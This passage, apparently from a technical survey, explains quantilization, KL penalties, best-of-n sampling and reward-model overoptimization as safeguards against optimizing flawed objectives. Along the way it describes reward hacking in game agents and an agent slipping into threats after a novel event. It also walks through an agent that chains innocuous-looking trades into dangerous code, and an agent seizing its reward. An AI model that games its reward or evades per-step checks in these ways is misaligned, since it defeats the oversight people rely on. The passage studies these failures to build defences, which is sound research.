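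The proof doesn't use the proxy objective, so the limit holds however bad that objective is. The designers need to know only how much harm people do on average, not which actions are harmful.

The proof depends on several conditions. The agent has to draw from the same distribution whose harm the designers measured, but a trained system only approximates that distribution. An action also has to do the same harm no matter who takes it. If one hospital hires a temporary dermatologist, nobody suffers, but if a thousand hospitals running the same agent all try to hire one in the same week, some clinics may lose their staff. The bound also covers only one decision and assumes there are no hidden benefits that the agent might give up.

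### Choosing q from a tolerance

Suppose people's decisions have an expected harm of c, and the designers can tolerate an expected harm of B. The bound keeps the agent within the tolerance if c/q is no more than B, so:

q ≥ c / B

If people cause a disaster in one decision in a million, and the designers can accept one in ten thousand, q must be at least 0.01. If the acceptable rate equals the human rate, q must be 1 and the agent can only imitate people. If the acceptable rate is lower than the human rate, no quantilizer can guarantee meeting it, and even imitation is too dangerous.

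By the rule of three, the designers would need about 3 million human decisions without a disaster to be 95% confident that c is below one in a million. Testing the quantilizer directly against the limit of one in ten thousand would take only about 30,000 runs. But the human record may already exist, while each test run in the real world could cause the disaster that the designers want to avoid. The record still has to come from decisions like the ones the agent will make.

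A larger q is sometimes better than the smallest one the tolerance allows. If the average hidden harm under D is at most k, the agent's true result is at least its average score minus k/q. The next table applies this to the clinic, assuming the hospital knows only that its managers leave at most ten patients without care on average.

| q | Average number off the list | Limit on those still needing care (10/q) | Guaranteed result |
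|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 159 | 10 | 149 |
| 0.2 | 383 | 50 | 333 |
| 0.1 | 466 | 100 | 366 |
| 0.05 | 582 | 200 | 382 |
| 0.01 | 1,310 | 1,000 | 310 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 10,000 | −5,000 |

As q shrinks, the score rises, but eventually the possible harm rises faster. Of these settings, 0.05 has the best guarantee. If k were 200 instead of 10, every guarantee would be negative, so the agent should do nothing. Taylor's later analysis includes the option of doing nothing and treats the proxy as an estimate that is accurate on average for ordinary actions but may be badly wrong for any particular one.

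### In what sense is quantilizing optimal?

The quantilizer has the highest average score of any method that keeps expected harm to at most 1/q times that of D, no matter which actions turn out to be harmful.

If a method made one action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, and all the harm came from that action, the method would be more than 1/q times as harmful as D and would break the requirement. Every acceptable method must therefore keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 100%.

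This rules out some natural alternatives. A designer could give common human actions a bonus on top of their usual score and have the agent maximize the total. But the agent would then always take the same action. If that action were running weekend clinics, it would be 25 times as likely as under D. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the problem is worse with a continuous choice, such as the exact size of a dose. Any single value then has a probability of zero under D, so there is no limit on how much more harmful the agent could be.

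A quantilizer is optimal for the worst case, and designers who know more can do better. If they suspect that the highest scores are the least trustworthy, they can cut off the top as well as the bottom. An agent that ignored the clinic's top 1% and drew from the next 9% would run weekend clinics 44% of the time and hire a dermatologist 56% of the time. It would remove an average of 372 patients from the list, none of whom would still need care. The 0.1-quantilizer achieves almost the same result but sometimes deletes the list. If designers have no reason to distrust the highest scores, the harm could just as well be in the next 9%, and cutting off the top would offer no extra protection.

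### When imitation or optimization is better

Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be bad. Carey drops this assumption and writes the true reward of an action as U + I, where U is the score the agent can see and I is the hidden part, which can be positive or negative. Carey still assumes that people's behavior is reasonably good, meaning that the average of I under D is at least −k. Carey explains that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it properly.

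The best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed reward, whatever the hidden part turns out to be. Which strategy that is depends on how large the hidden part can get. In the table, m is a fixed limit and E means an average.

| Hidden part of the reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most m, but losses have no limit | Quantilizing, with a suitable q | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)m/q |
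| At least −m, but gains have no limit | Optimizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | (highest U) − m, or E_D[U] − k |
| No limit on losses or gains | Imitating | E_D[U] − k |

When m is zero, the top row gives the same guarantee as in the clinic. A positive m weakens the guarantee because hidden gains can offset hidden losses in the average. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden gain of 10 and the other half has a hidden loss of 10, so the average is zero. If the losses are all in the half with the higher scores, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 10 every time.

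In the middle row, the hidden loss is at most m whatever the agent does. The actions a quantilizer never takes could have large hidden gains, while every action it does take loses m. It would then lose as much as a maximizer and score lower. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of optimizing and imitating.

Limited losses don't by themselves make optimizing the best choice, though. In the clinic, at most 5,000 patients can lose their care, but there are also no hidden gains. The maximizer's guarantee is then zero, compared with 382 for the 0.05-quantilizer, because all 5,000 patients the maximizer takes off the list might still need care.

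Without limits on the hidden part, a quantilizer guarantees nothing. Any agent that departs from D takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The hidden part could be a huge loss on the first and a huge gain on the second, which cancel out when people act. For example, the 0.1-quantilizer never writes letters to family doctors because they take few patients off the list, but those letters might teach doctors to spot melanomas early and save many lives.

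Taylor raised a related worry that most ordinary actions might eventually turn out very well or very badly, in ways that people can't foresee but a very intelligent system could. When people choose the actions, the good and bad effects would roughly cancel out. A quantilizer with a flawed score could keep most of the actions that turn out badly and discard those that turn out well.

An agent with wide freedom to act in the world is probably closest to the bottom row, where only imitation is safe. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than people is enough and the designers have reason to think the agent won't displace large unseen benefits.

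### What if people sometimes cause disasters?

The bound multiplies the harm already in the base distribution. If managers deleted the waiting list 2% of the time instead of 0.1%, a quantilizer with a q of 0.02 would delete it every time. Designers can raise q or remove from D the disasters they recognize. If the hospital blocks the agent from deleting the list, the average harm under D falls from 9.5 patients to about 4.5, and q can be about half as large for the same tolerance. Blocking known disasters doesn't help with those nobody has thought of.

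Copying people also makes a quantilizer less likely to build a maximizer to do its work, as a satisficer may. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will rarely do this if people would consider it bizarre. This protection will weaken if people start delegating their own tasks to powerful optimizers, because doing so would then be normal.

A base distribution that isn't based on human behavior can be much more dangerous. If all ten of the clinic's actions were equally likely under D, each would have a probability of 10%, and a 0.1-quantilizer would always delete the list.

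Randomness can also be safe but useless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that works on the software for an electricity grid. If the agent took random actions, it would be unlikely to write even one change that the power company accepted, so it could hardly cause a blackout. Picking one of the clinic's ten actions at random can do real damage because each is a complete plan that someone could carry out, whereas picking random keystrokes almost never does. But a quantilizer based on random keystrokes would need an extremely small q to find anything useful, and the bound would then be almost meaningless.

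### Separate choices add up

An agent that quantilizes each of n decisions separately can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as people to take a particular sequence of actions. Suppose people would carry out a certain ten-step fraud once in a trillion attempts at a task. With a q of 0.1 at each step, the agent could be ten billion times as likely to carry it out, raising the chance to 1% per attempt.

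Taylor's example is an agent that buys or sells one share every minute. People would do either with equal probability, and the agent can make no single trade more than twice as likely as it is for people. But if another computer recorded each trade as a 0 or a 1 and ran the result as a program after a million trades, the agent could write the code for a dangerous AI, even though each trade would look ordinary.

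One remedy is to quantilize the whole plan once. Taylor compares the two methods using a pair of games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. All numbers are equally likely under D, and q is one-eighth. An agent that quantilizes each game separately picks two numbers above 0.875 and earns 1.875 on average. People choose two such numbers only once in 64 tries, so any harm that comes from the combination is up to 64 times as likely. If the agent quantilizes the pair instead, it picks any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. It earns about 1.67 on average, and no combination is more than eight times as likely as under D.

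This protection leaves the agent less room to optimize as the task gets longer. If a whole task may be at most 100 times as harmful as when people do it, and the agent divides this factor equally among ten separate decisions, q has to be about 0.63 for each. With 100 decisions, q has to be about 0.955, so the agent can discard only the worst 4.5% of actions at each step and would behave almost as if it were imitating people.

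Separate choices are less of a problem if their harms add up. When an agent handles 100 unrelated referrals, and each decision is at most ten times as harmful as a person's, the total harm is also at most ten times as great. The designers must then be sure that no combination of choices does harm that the individual choices don't, a condition that isn't met in the share trader example.

### Quantilizing in a changing environment

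In many tasks, one action changes the situation for the next. Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to such tasks in 2018. Kosoy assumes that the hidden penalty depends only on the state the agent is in, and compares how much of its time the agent spends in each state with how much a trusted reference policy spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The guaranteed value of the agent's policy is:

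average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the reference policy's time there)

Here η is the largest average hidden penalty that the reference policy can incur. Suppose η is 2 points, and the reference policy spends 1% of its time changing patients' records. If the agent spends 5% of its time changing records, and no other state's share rises by as large a factor, the ratio is 5 and the guarantee is the average reward minus 10 points. If the agent enters a state that the reference policy never visits, there is no guarantee.

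The best policy maximizes the guaranteed value. If future rewards lose a fixed percentage of their value with each step, this policy can depend on the current state alone. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds the policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so the task is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, the algorithm needs a complete and correct model of a finite environment.

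Kosoy's assumption also rules out harm that depends on a whole history of actions. The share trader's designers could include the file of past trades in the state, but that would bring back the original problem, because the agent could make one harmful file enormously more likely than the reference policy would.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) examines a different multi-step problem, in which the observed reward is false in some states. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with a high enough observed reward, goes there and stays. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, observed rewards are spread evenly over that range, and 1% of states have a false one. If the agent requires an observed reward of at least 0.9, a tenth of the states qualify, and at most a tenth of those have a false reward. Its expected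 true reward is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximizer might go to a state with a false reward and get no true reward.

This method doesn't need a human base distribution, because the false states are assumed to be rare. But the agent wanders through every state, which is acceptable only if it can always leave the states it enters, so the method is unsuitable for tasks with irreversible mistakes.

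### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short answer?

In 2021 a LessWrong user called itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer performs about as well as an optimizer whose answer is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. That limit is about 6.6 bits when q is 0.01, enough to pick one item from a list of 100, and about 20 bits when q is one in a million.

The argument works in both directions. Given a fixed list of random draws from D, about one in every 1/q is in the top fraction q, so an optimizer needs about log₂(1/q) bits to name the position of one. Conversely, suppose D consists of random computer programs, with shorter ones more likely. An n-bit program then makes up roughly a 2⁻ⁿ share of D, so a quantilizer with q slightly smaller than that share will do at least as well as the best n-bit program. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by limiting its output and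 were generally dissatisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers fail too.

The two designs may perform equally well, but one can still be more dangerous. If the best short answer is harmful, an optimizer gives it every time, whereas a quantilizer still keeps to its bound. The second half of the argument also depends on a base distribution in which every short program is fairly likely, and human behavior is not like that. But the comparison correctly shows how dangerous a very small q can be, since 20 bits is enough to pick out one plan from a million. Repetition makes this worse, because an agent that makes 100 separate choices with a q of 0.01 has about 664 bits to work with.

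The comparison also shows how little a cautious quantilizer can achieve, because the bound limits good actions as much as bad ones. If one researcher in a billion would think of a certain cure, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of proposing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly objects that weak optimization in general restricts all of an agent's planning, harmful or not, and so is likely to reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

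That objection is convincing for tasks that need ideas people almost never have, but weaker for tasks that people already sometimes do well, such as running a clinic, because the agent only has to do more often what the better managers do. Marklund and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to accept some loss of performance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent pursuing a fixed objective based only on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount prevents this and produces valuable results.

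### What if only harmful actions score well?

Suppose the hospital scores its agent on the number of patients who come off the list within an hour. The only actions that would score above zero are deleting the list and dropping people who missed a call. With a q of 0.01, the agent would always do one of these, and a larger q would only mix in actions that are no better than random. The bound still holds, but the agent is useless, and the hospital needs a better way to score it.

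In less extreme cases, a smaller q can help or do harm. An action can score very high because it is very good or because its score is badly wrong. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of a smaller q depends on which of these has the heavier tail, meaning which produces extreme values more often. If extremely good actions are more common than extreme errors, choosing from a smaller top fraction keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further selection first stops helping and then does harm. Designers often can't tell which case they are in, because they can see the scores but not the errors.

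They can also choose a task that has a safe way to score well. The hospital could cap the count at 400 patients, which it knows weekend clinics can achieve. The agent would then pick at random, in proportion to D, from the actions within 10% of the highest possible score. Three actions qualify: deleting the list, dropping people who missed a call, and running weekend clinics. Their combined probability under D is 5%, so this is the same as quantilizing with a q of 0.05, and the harm is at most 20 times that of the managers. Without the cap, only deleting the list would be within 10% of the highest score.

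### Limiting the agent's impact in one area

An ordinary quantilizer limits every kind of harm by the same factor, including kinds that the designers have no reason to expect. Taylor also proposed a targeted version. As MIRI describes it, the designers require the agent to have a low impact only in a restricted domain that they specify. The agent can then gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

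In the clinic example, the hospital might worry only about changes to patients' records. It could require that no change to the records be more than ten times as likely as when managers are in charge, and let the agent search freely for the best timetable. If there are a million possible timetables, the agent could find the best one, which an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer would rarely do.

The guarantee then covers only harm that comes through the records. If the best timetable on paper leaves nurses too tired to notice mistakes, the bound does not prevent the agent from choosing it. The designers therefore have to know where harm could come from, which an ordinary quantilizer does not require.

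## Do quantilization and similar methods work in trained models?

A trained quantilizer only approximates its base distribution, so its guarantee may not hold. In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing simple games.

### Carey's three tasks

In each task, the score the agent received differed from what Carey wanted it to do.

| Task | Score given to the agent | What Carey wanted | What an optimizer did | Human runs |
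|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a car out of a valley | How far right the car is at each moment | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper: move a simulated one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball | 380 |

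The optimizers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise its score. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by that score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy those runs. When q is 1, the network copies all the runs, which is plain imitation.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizers in all three tasks, but they rarely beat an agent that copied every run. The only quantilizer that did much better than this imitator was the one in Hopper with a q of 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

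In theory, quantilizing should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only task that met the conditions for a quantilizer's guarantee. It worked better in Hopper, perhaps because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so ranking the runs by lean picked out good ones. The amount of data may also have mattered, since the top 1% was 38 runs in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The experiments were small, so they show that quantilizing can help a trained agent but are weak evidence about large language models.

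### What language model developers use instead

No lab appears to have documented using quantilization. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites only three papers on it, including Carey's. Developers do use two related methods, best-of-n sampling and KL penalties. Both usually rely on a reward model, a program trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they would prefer.

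In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so:

P(y) ≤ n × P₀(y)

Here P₀(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y on a single try, and P(y) is the probability that best-of-n returns it. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap but behaves slightly differently. With q = 1/10, it always returns an answer from the top tenth, while best-of-10 does so only 65% of the time, because the other 35% of the time none of its samples is that good.

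A KL penalty works during training. KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one:

KL = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / P₀(y))

The developer trains the model to maximize its average reward minus β × KL, where β is the strength of the penalty. If U(y) is the reward for an answer, the ideal result is:

P(y) = P₀(y) × e^(U(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty limits the average of ln(P/P₀), but a single answer can still become far more likely than before.

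The next table applies all three methods to the clinic whose agent had to shorten a waiting list. The base distribution is again how often managers choose each action. With a β of about 730, the KL penalty allows the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The averages in the last two rows use unrounded percentages.

| | Managers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 | KL penalty |
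|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the list | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 43% |
| Drop anyone who misses one call | 0.9% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Run weekend clinics | 4% | 40% | 31% | 3% |
| Hire a temporary dermatologist | 5% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| Sort referrals with software | 10% | 0 | 24% | 7% |
| Send appointment reminders | 15% | 0 | 9% | 9% |
| Anything else | 65% | 0 | 1% | 33% |
| Average number off the list | 159 | 466 | 430 | 2,260 |
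| Of these, still needing care | 9.5 | 95 | 93 | 2,160 |

The KL penalty makes deleting the list 430 times as likely as it is for managers, because that one action scores so much higher than the rest. The gap is wider for rarer actions. If managers would do something once in a million decisions, best-of-10 would do it at most once in 100,000, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats would allow it 20% of the time.

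*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on an AI safety forum, explains that the KL penalty and the quantilizer are both related to Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable setting called its order. At order 1 it equals the KL divergence, and at infinite order it depends only on the largest factor by which any output's probability increases, which is what a quantilizer limits.

The post also gives a reason to prefer the weaker limit. Suppose an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do, so its attempts to imitate people almost never produce a solution. A quantilizer based on those attempts will usually fail too, unless q is tiny. An agent with a KL penalty can learn to solve the puzzle, though possibly in a very inhuman way.

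Best-of-n also takes more computation as n grows. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, calls sampling from a language model a natural way to build a quantilizer but says the result is probably not worth the computation. A q of one in a million provides 20 bits of optimization but would take about a million samples. The post also warns that a language model's rarest outputs may not resemble anything a trustworthy person would write. A reader replied that quantilizers only have to be safer than optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from.

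### Too much optimization makes answers worse

Reward models are imperfect proxies, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model optimizes for one. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and used the large model's scores as the true reward.

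The true reward rose at first and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks when d is a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the true reward would peak at a KL divergence of 4 nats, roughly best-of-147, and the whole gain would be gone at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

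They converted n into a KL divergence with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula's result can be far too high. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

In these experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not measurably increase true reward at a given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method may be wrong for the other.

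Some developers train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization with this approach too, and the formula that describes over-optimization in reinforcement learning fit those results well.

More data makes a reward model safer to optimize against, but progress is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement from M comparisons and a KL budget of K. It grows roughly in proportion to:

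√(the smaller of ln M and K)

A developer should therefore raise the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful budget but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. In experiments over this range, the square-root formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward, though a plain logarithm fit about equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiments again used a large reward model in place of people. The derivation also assumes rewards follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare.

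### When the reward model makes huge errors

Without that assumption, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. The errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², so that one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. If a model starts giving such answers one time in 1,000, its average reward rises by at least one point, while its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million one time in a million, the reward also rises by at least one point, with a KL divergence of about 0.00001 nats, and neither change makes the model more useful.

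Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, weakening the penalty keeps improving the answers.

They found a similar problem with an agent that picks at random among all answers above a reward threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to true value, almost every answer above a very high threshold is there because of an error. The average true value of those answers then falls back to what it was with no threshold. A quantilizer with a very small q would lose its advantage over the base model in the same way.

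Existing reward models may not have this fault. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests are weaker evidence about future reward models. The reassuring proof also assumes that a reward model's errors are unrelated to true value, but the errors of current models probably are related to it.

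Developers can avoid the problem by capping the reward. If the clinic counted no more than 400 patients for any action, an agent with a KL penalty would have no more reason to delete the list than to run weekend clinics.

### What an imitator can't rule out

All these methods measure how far a system departs from a base model. A base model that imitates people will give some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues explain this with an idealized imitator that considers every possible theory of how people behave and gives simpler theories more weight.

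Suppose the imitator has read a million polite emails from a hospital's staff. One theory is that the staff are always polite. Another is that they are polite until the hospital changes its name, and then start making threats. Both fit the emails perfectly, so the evidence can't favor either. The second theory starts with less weight only because it takes longer to describe. If its description is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first theory's weight, and that ratio stays the same until the name changes.

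An agent trained by reinforcement learning can exploit this by making threats once the name changes, if they earn more reward. After the first few threats, the imitator assigns most of its probability to the second theory, which predicts more of them, so further threats add almost no KL divergence. The whole switch adds at most 20 bits (about 14 nats), no matter how long the agent continues.

Cohen and colleagues prove that when any simple event happens for the first time, an agent can use it to switch to a policy with almost the highest possible reward. More training data offers little protection, because simple new events keep occurring. Developers of self-driving cars have the same trouble, because even enormous datasets are missing some road conditions.

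A quantilizer would limit this failure better. If it chose a whole plan at once with a q of 0.01, anything with a one-in-a-million probability under the imitator would happen at most one time in 10,000. But if the agent quantilized every sentence separately, the increases in probability would multiply, as they did for the share trader.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Its KL divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

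The agents learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which the model assigned a high probability to further silence. At 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies.

A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to a student who said things like "I didn't want to bother you." The limit therefore kept the agent close to the original model, but probably not to the people that model had learned from.

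In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations did not reduce the problem, so developers should monitor the total KL divergence as well as the average per word.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can push an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show. It doesn't confirm the more alarming part of the theory, in which a capable agent uses a new event to take control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show this.

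### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any theory that is still reasonably plausible. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. In this invented example, three theories about the clinic's managers are still plausible.

| Action | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Cautious imitator |
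|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send reminders | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Extend weekday hours | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Delete the list | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than people to take a given action. A KL limit based on the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one based on people. If people would never delete the list, an agent under this limit can't delete it either.

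Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at a realistic scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the group might overlook the same theory. The agent would also need people available to answer its questions, though in theory it would ask less and less often. And an agent that stays close to human behavior can't do some of what a more capable system could.

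### Newer penalties

Other researchers have looked for remedies that work with existing models. Most of their tests used small models answering questions with checkable answers, rather than agents that could do serious harm.

One option is to replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of each change in probability and so punishes large increases much more. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply it while selecting answers, without retraining the model. The resulting probabilities are:

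P(y) = P₀(y) × (U(y) − λ) / β, or zero if U(y) is below λ

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely. With a KL penalty of the same strength, an answer could become up to about 22,000 times as likely.

The method's performance provably stays above a guaranteed level however many answers it samples, whereas best-of-n can keep getting worse as it samples more. In one test, a small model, Phi-3-Mini, answered school math problems with up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with giving a single answer.

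| Reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The penalty clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison somewhat favored the penalty, because the researchers tuned β but not the number of samples for best-of-n.

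Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, even if the reward model scores some of them correctly. They instead lower each answer's reward according to how unfamiliar it looks. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When its prediction for a new answer is far off, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score accurately.

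With 512 samples per question, this correction raised accuracy on the same kind of math problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. On harder reasoning questions from other fields, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer reached 22.1%. Developers get better results by dropping a reward model that poor than by correcting it.

The right amount of caution may also vary by prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate for each prompt how many of the sampled answers score close to the maximum. If there are few, their method behaves more like a KL penalty, so that it can pick out the rare good answer. If there are many, it behaves more like the chi-squared penalty, because small scoring errors could then determine which answer is chosen. In tests on math, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, it reached higher true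 rewards than the chi-squared penalty and avoided the later decline of best-of-n. Its estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and because they use only the reward model's scores, they can't distinguish good answers from those scored highly by mistake.
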